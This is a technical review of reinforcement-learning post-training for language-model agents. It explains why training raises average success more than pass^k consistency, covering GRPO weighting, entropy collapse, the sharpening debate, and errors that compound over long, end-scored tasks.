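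Developers often modify GRPO to give extra weight to hard examples so that the model keeps exploring, which instead reduces the weight on tasks the model already usually solves. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a version that multiplies each task's update by its failure rate, 1 − p, and find that it has effectively the same result as the prioritized sampling used for Kimi k1.5. The weight on a small gain becomes √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 but only 0.23 at p = 0.95. They show that this amounts to adding a bonus that is largest at p = 0.5, so the objective encourages the model to keep some probability on wrong answers.

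Choosing which tasks to practise has a similar effect. Methods that select tasks by their predicted success rate usually aim for p = 0.5, according to Okonkwo and colleagues, whose sampler targets about 0.29 with groups of eight. On the 7B model, it beat uniform sampling by 4.2 points on AIME 2024, a hard competition, but by only 1.4 on the easier MATH500. The sampler can also target pass^k, which made the model more consistent on easy problems but reduced the total number of problems it could solve at all. The explanation fits these recipes better than it fits plain GRPO, because they deliberately train less on tasks the model nearly always solves.

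### The shared optimum

Average success, arcsin √p and p^k all rise with p and are highest when every task has p = 1. A model that reached that point would have a perfect average and a perfect pass^k, whichever of the three it was trained to maximize. Davis and Recht argue that, for the whole family of objectives, the choice of h is superfluous if the model is flexible enough and training finds the best solution, though it may affect how training gets there. They compare the debate over GRPO to arguments about which of two loss functions to use for a classifier when both lead to the same decision boundary, and they see no reason to prefer any h to plain p.

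The argument is correct as far as it goes, and it shows that rewarding the average does not make unreliable behaviour optimal. A technical exception arises when training penalizes drift from the starting model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best policy for pass@k under such a penalty and finds that this policy keeps some probability on failures. For k = 1, which is average success, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of success by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a task that starts at 50% would end at 88%, which gives a pass^8 of only 36%. With β = 0.1, it would end above 99.99%. The exception therefore matters only when the penalty is heavy, and some trainers, including Okonkwo and colleagues, use no penalty.

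That leaves the ways in which training can fall short of the optimum, the most obvious being that it stops too early. In the two-action model, with small steps and a constant learning rate, training on average success takes 3.4 times as long to get from 95% to 99% as it took to get from 50% to 95%. The ratio is about 2.9 for GRPO with groups of eight, and less than 0.5 for training on pass^8. As average success rises from 95% to 99%, pass^8 rises from 66% to 92%, so someone watching only the average could easily decide that the run had finished before most of that gain.

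Real models have billions of parameters and optimizers that rescale their steps, so these ratios are only a rough guide. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, where problems cannot affect one another and every method approaches the same end point, the objective changed the speed of learning. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that started out hardest averaged 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. More training would presumably close the gap. If stopping early were the full explanation, the mismatch would be hard to distinguish from unfinished learning.

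A model may also be too limited to do well on every task, so the trainer has to accept a compromise between tasks. *Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that average success determines only the mean of the failure rates across problems, and that the ranking of two models on the mean can reverse on another measure of the same failure rates. Suppose an uneven model solves two tasks at 95% and 20%, and a balanced model solves them at 80% and 60%. The balanced model has the higher average, 70% against 57.5%, but its pass^8 is only 9%, against 33% for the uneven model. A trainer who rewards average success would rightly pick the balanced model and lose most of the reliability.

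Noise in the environment can also keep p below 1, for example when a simulated customer gives wrong order numbers. A different objective doesn't help in those cases.

### When improving one task harms another

A trade like the one between those two models can occur during training even if the model has spare capacity, because all tasks share the same parameters. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studies this for pass@k. It defines two prompts as interfering negatively if a small update that raises the success rate on one tends to lower it on the other. The gradients of the two success rates then have a negative inner product, meaning they point in broadly opposite directions.

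Researchers have found that training on pass@k can lower average success, even though the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction on any single prompt. The objectives differ in how much weight they give each prompt. Pass@k multiplies a prompt's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. This factor is large for prompts the model rarely solves and almost zero for those it nearly always solves. If updates that help on the hard prompts hurt on the others, this reweighting can make the combined update lower average success.

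The paper's smallest example has two prompts that look almost identical to the model but have opposite correct answers. The model solves one 86% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Optimizing pass@10 gives almost no weight to the easy prompt. A single large step on pass@10 raises it from 83% to 95% but lowers average success from 48% to 46%.

The effect also appears in real training. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on a pass@8 objective in five runs of 500 steps, and tested it on 500 new mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while average success fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two objectives also came into conflict during training. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, started at +0.03, was negative at step 125 and reached −0.25 by the end.

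That is good evidence that interference exists and that the choice of objective can affect more than speed, but it is only indirect evidence about pass^k. The same algebra applies to pass^k with the weights k·p^(k−1), which fall almost entirely on tasks the model already solves. A small step to increase average success would therefore lower pass^k only if it tended to harm those tasks.

In a separate test on two larger models, Barakat and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Updates for easy problems agreed with the direction that raised average success, while updates for hard problems opposed it. This suggests that ordinary training on average success should usually raise pass^k too, and that the danger comes from methods that put extra weight on hard tasks. However, the test looked only at gradients in each model's last layer and left out all problems of medium difficulty, which account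 for most of the gap between average success and pass^k.

Barakat and colleagues also prove that, without negative interference, no two pass@k objectives can conflict. Their proof requires only nonnegative weights, so it covers pass^k as well. If an agent's tasks all help one another, a small enough step along the gradient of average success cannot lower pass^k, though it may raise pass^k more slowly than a step aimed at pass^k would.

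Customer-service tasks seem a likely place for interference because they can closely resemble the two-prompt example. A request that the shop's rules allow may differ from one they forbid by a single date in the order record. An update that makes the agent more likely to issue refunds then helps with the first request and harms the second. But if such conflicts dominated training, pass^k should sometimes have fallen as the average rose, and mean pass^k never fell in Chen and colleagues' twelve comparisons on τ²-bench. Those runs don't rule out that interference held pass^k below what a different weighting of the same tasks would have achieved.

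## Second explanation: training concentrates behaviour without removing its errors

The second explanation is that training may never produce a perfectly reliable agent, even if such an agent would earn the most reward, because training narrows behaviour. Each update makes whatever succeeded more likely, so token entropy falls and the model stops trying alternatives. Mistakes that it hadn't yet learned to avoid then become habits. Researchers have documented the narrowing well, at least for mathematics, and have some evidence that mistakes become habits. But consistent mistakes would not explain the gap between average success and pass^k, because that gap comes from tasks the agent sometimes solves, and an agent that always makes the same mistake on a task fails it every time.

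### How updates lower entropy

Suppose the refund agent has found the order and is choosing between refunding one item (correct, probability 0.9) and refunding the whole order (probability 0.1). *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives how a GRPO update changes the entropy at such a point. Whether entropy rises or falls depends on how likely the sampled token was and on whether its rollout did better or worse than its group's average.

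| Sampled token | Rollout with positive advantage | Rollout with negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In their approximation, a token counts as likely if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.72.

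Training is not symmetrical like the table, because a model samples its likely tokens more often and those tokens tend to appear in the better rollouts. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this effect, based on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which it mostly was throughout the paper's runs. Hao and colleagues accept the direction of the effect but dispute the formula's precision. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.05 with the measured changes, compared with about 0.4 for their own predictions.

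Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, on mathematics and programming with nothing to hold entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They fitted the relation between entropy H and test performance R with

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. Performance then has a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. If this were a general law, a model could gain accuracy only by giving up entropy, and progress would end when the entropy ran out.

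Higher accuracy doesn't seem to always require lower entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that held entropy near its starting level. Accuracy kept rising and ended at 34.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed.

Jin and colleagues also separated the effects of successes and failures. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages reduced entropy to 0.015, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left it at 0.88. So rewarding successes drives the collapse in entropy, as Hao and colleagues also found. But entropy alone is a poor guide to how good a model has become, since the two models' average success rates across five mathematics benchmarks ended within half a point of each other.

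### When an error becomes a habit

In the refund example, both updates that lower entropy are right, because one makes the single-item refund more likely and the other makes the whole-order refund less likely. If the probabilities were swapped, the agent would refund the whole order nine times in ten. A failed rollout would then make the common mistake less likely, a successful one would make the rare correct choice more likely, and both would raise entropy. An outcome reward therefore works against a confident error whenever the group contains at least one success.

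Training can't correct an error when all eight rollouts on a task fail. That happens 92% of the time at a success rate of 1%, but only 6% of the time at 30%. Errors should therefore become entrenched mainly on tasks that the model almost never solves. They may also persist on tasks outside the training set, where a habit from other tasks can carry over without any reward to correct it.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) has some direct evidence. It compares 256 answers per question from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after training, using answer entropy, which measures the spread of final answers regardless of how the model reached them. Answer entropy fell at every difficulty level, including on questions the starting model had almost never solved. On harder questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer, which made even an occasional right answer less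 likely.

Falling entropy is also associated with overconfidence. Jin and colleagues studied a model that, before training, gave higher average token probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the difference, so the model's confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether it was right. Adding a term that lowered entropy made this worse, and adding one that kept entropy higher made it milder. Because the researchers deliberately varied the entropy term, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it comes from four settings on one model.

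### The sharpening debate

Sharpening means that training only moves probability among things the model could already do. If that is all training does, it should raise average success without enlarging the set of tasks the model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a long debate about sharpening with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32B starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

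Later work on similar training mostly supports this. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), every model tested, from 1B to 14B parameters, lost more solvable problems through training than it gained. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a Qwen3-14B model whose average success rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had only 30 problems, so that fall amounts to one problem, and Verma notes that longer training recipes might behave differently.

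Guesswork may inflate the starting models' results. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) points to a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Random guessing among those values would give the right answer at least once in 128 attempts about 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read the model's working on the hardest school-level questions. The starting model had solved 25 of these in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 24 of them it had reached the answer with valid working at least once. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, but it makes pass@k at large k hard to interpret when there are few possible answers.

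The outcome of this debate matters less for every-attempt success than it might seem, because the same change can lower pass@k and raise pass^k.

### What concentration does to pass^k

The table uses three tasks with success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and assumes that each has one strategy that works and one that doesn't. In this example, training concentrates the model on whichever strategy was already more likely, right or wrong. The middle row shows partial concentration, which squares the odds of success on each task.

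| Concentration | Success rates | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Partial | 0.99, 0.69, 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Full | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Full concentration more than quadruples pass^8 and closes the 45-point gap between pass^8 and average success. But the agent now fails the third task every time, so pass@8 falls by 31 points, the kind of loss that Yue and colleagues found.

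This is a pessimistic picture of training, because reward would normally raise the third task's success rate too. In groups of eight attempts, a task with a 0.3 success rate almost always provides some successes to learn from. The gap would also close if all three tasks went to 1, because concentrating on either the right or the wrong strategy leaves no task with an intermediate success rate.

Trained agents still solve many tasks on some attempts and fail them on others, as the splits described earlier showed. Concentration can explain the tasks they never solve, but it can't by itself explain these mixed results.

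A lack of exploration alone does not explain the low reliability any better. At a success rate of 0.6, the model has already found a way to solve the task, and 98% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures for the trainer to compare.

### Confident tokens, uncertain results

The collapse of entropy in many of these models does not necessarily mean that their behaviour has become concentrated, because token entropy is an average over positions, while a task's result depends on the whole attempt.

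Suppose an agent makes twenty decisions in a conversation and takes the usual option 98% of the time at each. The entropy at each decision is only 0.10, and the average entropy over the whole attempt would be even lower, because most of the agent's tokens are routine wording with almost no uncertainty. Yet the agent takes the usual option at all twenty decisions in just 67% of attempts. If any departure ruins the task, pass^8 is 4%. To reach a pass^8 of 90%, the agent would have to take the usual option about 99.93% of the time at each decision.

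*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports this combination in real models. After training with GSPO, average token entropy on mathematics benchmarks was below 0.1, while answer entropy ranged from 1.6 to 4.9. With natural logarithms, 1.6 corresponds to about five equally likely answers and 4.9 to more than a hundred. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) also notes that token entropy and answer diversity can diverge during training. It distinguishes uncertainty about the wording that structures a response from uncertainty about its content.

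Training also acts unevenly on tokens. Verma scored 2,048 tokens of mathematical text with a model before and after reinforcement learning, and the most uncertain 5% accounted for half of the total change in log-probability. Many uncertain choices can still remain uncertain after training. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that the positions with the highest entropy before and after a DAPO run overlapped by more than 86%, and that tokens that started with high entropy tended to gain more of it. DAPO loosens the limit on how far unlikely tokens can rise in probability, which helps to keep entropy high, so ordinary GRPO may leave fewer choices open.

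A single choice can greatly affect a long interaction. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents that use tools over 75 or more turns. An early decision can determine which source the agent trusts and which searches it makes. If the model takes the same path to the right answer in nine attempts out of ten, the remaining attempt still goes in a completely different direction.

An unpredictable simulated customer can also make results vary, even if the agent itself has zero entropy.

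That suggests a better version of the explanation, in which the model settles on an unreliable strategy. Suppose the refund agent usually acts on the customer's first description of the item, which works 70% of the time. Checking the description against the order works 98% of the time, but the agent does this in only one rollout in a hundred. A group of eight rollouts then includes a check about 8% of the time, and when it does, a success with the check gets the same advantage as a success without it. If the model stops exploring before checking becomes common, its success rate on the task stays near 70%, which gives a pass^8 of 6% instead of the 85% it would get by always checking.

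Under this version, some attempts do succeed while others fail. It also leads to the testable prediction that training that keeps more exploration should sometimes find the reliable strategy, and so raise pass^k more than it raises average success.

### A search agent before and after training

Yue and colleagues had found limits in mathematics but suggested that agents working over several turns might escape them. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use tools for at most T rounds. T matters because extra attempts can't always replace extra rounds. For example, an agent must find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality.

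They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions, using a group size of eight and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They trained a second copy on one example search for each of the same 200 questions. The agent's only tool searched ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems. As a control, 100 were mathematics problems without the tool. Another 100 were comparison questions, which need two independent searches. The last 100 were bridge questions like the one about the director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. The table gives percentages, with up to five rounds of tool use on the search questions.

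| Problems | Average success: before | GRPO | Imitation | pass@64: before | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.5 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Comparison | 18.6 | 27.8 | 39.8 | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Bridge | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On bridge questions, the GRPO agent did worse than the starting model when given one attempt but better when given about four or more. Its lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. It solved five bridge questions that the starting model never solved, and never solved one that the starting model did. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do while slightly reducing its single-attempt reliability.

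The evidence for the expansion is weak, because a split of five to one could easily be chance. A question with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so "never solved" doesn't mean unsolvable. On the mathematics control, where training made little difference, the GRPO agent gained three problems and lost three. The difference from imitation is more convincing, because the GRPO agent solved nine bridge questions that the imitation agent never did, while the imitation agent solved only one that the GRPO agent never did.

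The fall in average success on bridge questions is too large to come from random variation between attempts. But it was measured in a single training run, in which each update used only two questions and the reward did not rise steadily in the second half. A better-tuned run might not show the same fall.

The gain on comparison questions also depends on how many rounds the agents may use. With at most two rounds, the starting model averaged 31.6% and the GRPO agent 29.9%. With up to five, the starting model fell to 18.6% and the GRPO agent to 27.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from the GRPO agent's smaller drop when more rounds were allowed.

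Zhai and colleagues do not report pass^k, but average success on questions solved at least once, the measure used earlier for the Countdown puzzles, is a rough guide to consistency. With GRPO, this average rose from 23% to 32% on comparison questions but fell from 47% to 41% on bridge questions. On bridge questions, the agent therefore seems to have become less consistent while solving slightly more questions at least once, whereas sharpening would have made it more consistent while solving fewer questions at least once.

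The GRPO agent's searches had not become narrower either. Across 64 attempts at a bridge question, the starting model produced an average of 40.1 different search sequences, the GRPO agent 45.5 and the imitation agent 14.7. The imitation agent was the least successful on bridge questions but the most successful on comparison questions, so narrower behaviour helped or hurt depending on the task. Zhai and colleagues did not repeat the test at other sampling temperatures, which would have shown how much the results depend on sampling randomness.

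### Training that preserves entropy

If early narrowing traps models in unreliable strategies, limiting the drop in entropy during training should help. Cui and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, both aimed at the few tokens that contribute most to the drop. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes in their probabilities. According to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, a 32B model averaged 45.8% on reasoning benchmarks with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. For a 7B model, the average gain was only 2 points.

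Jin and colleagues found no such gain with their 7B model. GRPO and Clip-Cov both averaged 45.0%, and KL-Cov averaged 43.5%. But pass@64 rose from 71.3% with GRPO to 75.8% with Clip-Cov and 74.4% with KL-Cov. If anything, this suggests less consistency, because the same or slightly lower average success was spread over more problems.

*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) preserves entropy only where the model's leading candidates for the next token are close in probability. With a 1.5B model, this raised average success on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.3% under GRPO to 32.7%. The share of problems on which the most common answer was right rose much more, from 35.5% to 41.6%, but this majority-vote measure is a far weaker test of consistency than pass^k. With enough votes, a problem that the model gets right in 51% of attempts will almost certainly count as solved, even though its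 pass^8 is below 0.5%.

Dragoi and colleagues report the closest substitute for pass^k, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given proportion of its attempts (the threshold). Pass^8 is a weighted average of this share over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with 83% of the weight on thresholds above 0.8. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways and tested it on problems of a different kind from those in training. Reasoning Gym and OMEGA are collections of automatically generated problems. The right-hand column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it, and all figures are percentages.

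| Test and training | Average success | Solved in at least 20% of attempts | Solved in at least 80% | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, before | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning Gym, GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.3 |
| Reasoning Gym, KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 5.7 |
| OMEGA, before | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 13.8 |
| OMEGA, GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| OMEGA, KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 | 10.2 |

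On Reasoning Gym, KL-Cov had slightly lower average success than GRPO, but the share of problems it solved reliably was nearly eight points higher. GRPO left the middle group about as large as before, while KL-Cov cut it by almost two-thirds. This result is the best evidence here for the better version of the explanation, which predicts it. It also shows that a method designed to keep a model's token choices varied can make its results less varied.

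However, PPO, an older method without KL-Cov's protection, did almost as well on Reasoning Gym, with 55.7% of problems above the 80% mark and only 4.3% in between. Something other than entropy may separate GRPO from the other two. KL-Cov's lead was larger on OMEGA, but it also did much better on average there, so that result is weaker evidence about consistency in particular.

All these tests of entropy-preserving training are on mathematics. For agents, the evidence on entropy is more mixed and doesn't include pass^k. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* reports harmful concentration in its 2026 experiments, where plain reinforcement learning amplified control tokens too much, which disrupted the format of tool calls and made training stall or collapse. Alternating reinforcement learning with training on examples was more stable.

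But falling entropy can also be a sign of learning. *Long-MDR* treats it as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. In that case, training resumes from an earlier version of the model with a stronger entropy bonus. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) rewards agents for tool calls that reduce their entropy, because good calls often reduce it. One form of this reward improved performance, and another mainly made agents use fewer calls.

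## Third explanation: training episodes are short and scored only at the end

An agent that makes thirty tool calls can ruin a task with any one of them, so even a very low error rate per step spoils many attempts. According to this explanation, training leaves such errors in place for two reasons. First, agents practise on tasks shorter than the ones they later face, so they never properly learn the later steps. Second, a single score at the end doesn't show which step was wrong. Either problem can occur alone, since a trainer could use full-length tasks but give only a final score, or score every step of tasks that are too short.

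### How small errors add up

Small error rates compound over an attempt in the same way as the small departures in the earlier example of twenty decisions. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of making an error from which it doesn't recover. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing without one is

p = 0.99^30 = 0.74,

and pass^8 is 0.74^8, or 0.09. The agent gets 99% of its steps right and completes about three attempts in four, but it completes eight in a row less than a tenth of the time.

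Passing all eight attempts at this 30-step task requires 240 steps without an unrecovered error, so pass^8 equals the success rate on a single 240-step task. The table shows how quickly pass^8 falls as the error rate or task length increases.

| Unrecovered errors per step | 10 steps: p | 10 steps: pass^8 | 30 steps: p | 30 steps: pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
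| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

An agent that makes errors at 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five has the same 1% rate of unrecovered errors as an agent that makes errors at 1% of its steps and repairs none. Step accuracy alone doesn't determine p, and raising step accuracy to the power of 30 gives too low an answer for any agent that can notice and fix its mistakes.

Errors may also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by inserting mistakes into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. This effect matters most when the task can still be completed after the first error, because later errors change nothing if the first already guarantees failure.

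### Success on longer tasks

If the error rate is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that this model fitted agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks, with length measured by how long a human would take. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably declines during a task. If so, agents succeed more often on very long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts. But if both models predict 50% success at the same task length, agents succeed less often than the constant-rate model predicts on shorter tasks, where one would most hope for high reliability.

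*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) controlled the number of steps directly, using artificial tasks and nine models, most of them older. A constant error rate fit best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In the exceptions, success tended to be near-perfect up to some length and then fall sharply.

In one of the tasks, agents followed a hidden chain of links with their own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of four links, 87% of chains of eight and 13% of chains of sixteen. If its error rate had stayed constant after eight links, it would have completed about 76% of chains of sixteen. Mittal also found that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising error rate. But agents rarely recovered from their first error, so average accuracy would fall in later steps even if the chance of a first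 error stayed the same.

The decline also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models three attempts at each of 396 tasks. Average success was 76% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes and 52% on those that take two hours or more. In software engineering, the average share of subtasks completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 over that range, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a human most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls, so the time a task takes a human can be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

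Khanal and colleagues argue that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, and they give two models as examples. They treat long tasks, which take a human 30 minutes to two hours, as about four times the length of short ones. With a constant error rate, the success rate on long tasks would therefore be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. But eight of their ten models did better on long tasks than this predicts.

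All of this concerns average success. Khanal and colleagues define a curve of pass^k against task length but plot only average success, and Ord and Mittal look only at single attempts. We can therefore still only infer from the arithmetic how steeply pass^k falls as tasks get longer.

### Practising on short tasks

The clearest evidence about length comes from *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026). After training on correct examples of four-step tasks, the small model Qwen3-1.7B completed four-step tasks perfectly, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones.

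The model often chose the wrong action at later steps even when there were no earlier errors. In a separate test, it received a history in which every earlier step was correct and had to choose only the next action. Beyond the fourth step, it chose correctly 68.8% of the time on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on sixteen-step tasks. Four steps at 68.8% each give an overall success rate of 22%, close to the 25% observed. The model had not learned the later steps, but these also involved more accumulated material, which may have added to the difficulty.

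*h1* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, using school-level problems chained into multi-step ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 47% of four-problem chains, but it solved only 6.7%. Training on chains of up to three problems raised this to 15.6%, even though the four-problem chains were longer than any it had trained on.

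In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of turns allowed during GRPO training of tool-using agents. They trained 7B and 14B models on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping, and on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, then gave each model eight attempts at each test task. The table also gives the average success rate on tasks solved at least once, the rough guide to consistency used earlier for Countdown. All figures are percentages.

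| Model and test | Average success: 15 turns | 50 turns | Solved at least once: 15 turns | 50 turns | Average on tasks solved at least once: 15 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AppWorld | 21.5 | 31.1 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 51 | 63 |
| 14B, AppWorld | 56.6 | 65.8 | 71.2 | 80.6 | 79 | 82 |
| 7B, BFCL | 66.9 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 93 | 88 |
| 14B, BFCL | 68.8 | 64.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 93 | 87 |

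A higher turn limit made agents better and apparently more consistent on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps. It had the opposite effect on BFCL, where the 7B run became unstable. In a wider set of runs, gains levelled off at a limit of about 30 turns on AppWorld and 20 on BFCL. Episodes that are too short can therefore hurt agents, but lengthening them helps only up to a point.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) suggests why. In its experiments, web agents trained on their own successful attempts, with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. Agents trained with short limits often stopped too early in tests, even with many steps left. Those trained with longer limits learned more slowly and behaved more randomly, which makes repeated success less likely. *Long-MDR* reports a related problem with research agents, whose performance declined over a training run that allowed 75 turns from the start. Its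 main training run therefore began with a lower limit, which increased as the agent improved.

None of these reinforcement-learning experiments reports pass^k. The closest experiment used imitation instead. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to copy a stronger model's work in a computer terminal. They varied only how much of each example they used, then gave the resulting agents eight attempts at each task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

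| Tokens used from each example | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 2 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 5 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 6 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 4 |

Lengthening the training examples from 4,096 to 12,288 tokens increased successful attempts by 42% and tripled the number of tasks solved every time. This supports the claim about length, and the problem of credit can't explain the gain because imitation involves no final score. But the counts are tiny, never exceeding six tasks in the last column. The longest examples also led to fewer tasks solved every time than the 12,288-token examples did. Dang and colleagues got their best result, seven tasks, by training first on 8,192 tokens and then only on the longer examples that the model found easiest to predict.

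### One score for thirty steps

Even if training tasks are long enough, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training on a failed attempt with 29 good steps and 1 bad step makes all 30 less likely.

Over many attempts these mistakes partly cancel. In the 30-step example, a wrong action at a given step always leads to failure, so with a very large group its advantage is −1.69. The right action leads to success 74.7% of the time, slightly above the overall 74.0%, so its average advantage is +0.02. Training on the final score therefore does reinforce the right action on average, but each attempt containing it gets either +0.59 for a success or −1.69 for a failure. The wrong action gives a clearer signal, but it occurs at that step in only 8% of groups of eight.

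The noise gets worse as episodes get longer. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that the same action can receive different final rewards in different attempts, and argues that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A 0/1 reward has a variance of at most 0.25, but that variance can still grow relative to the effect of any one step.

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), GRPO helped on short tasks but did little on long ones when the model had learned from many poor actions before reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the small gain on long tasks to the final score, which rewards bad actions in successful attempts and penalises good ones in failed attempts. However, reinforcement learning substantially improved results on some long tasks that the model had almost never solved before, so a final score can evidently train an agent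 over many steps if the starting model is good enough.

### Better recovery without better steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) directly examined how such training affects individual steps. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on several kinds of task, using groups of 16. Two of the tasks allowed each step to be scored reliably. In FrozenLake, the agent moves across a grid to a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail, and revises it over up to ten turns.

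To compare steps fairly, the researchers placed Qwen3-4B and its trained version in the same situations, half taken from each version's attempts. They sampled 16 next actions from each version and averaged their quality. For FrozenLake, they scored each move by how well the agent would do if it played perfectly afterwards. For DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of tests that the submitted program passed.

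The trained model chose better actions than the starting model in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. It completed more tasks, but its steps were on average no better than before training, and perhaps slightly worse. They tended to be worse than the starting model's early in an attempt and better towards the end.

The result reversed after an error. In FrozenLake, the researchers created errors by making a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained version chose better actions in 65.7% of FrozenLake situations and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT situations. Continuing from these errors, it completed 51.3% of FrozenLake attempts and 38.5% of DeepCoder-MT attempts, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the starting model.

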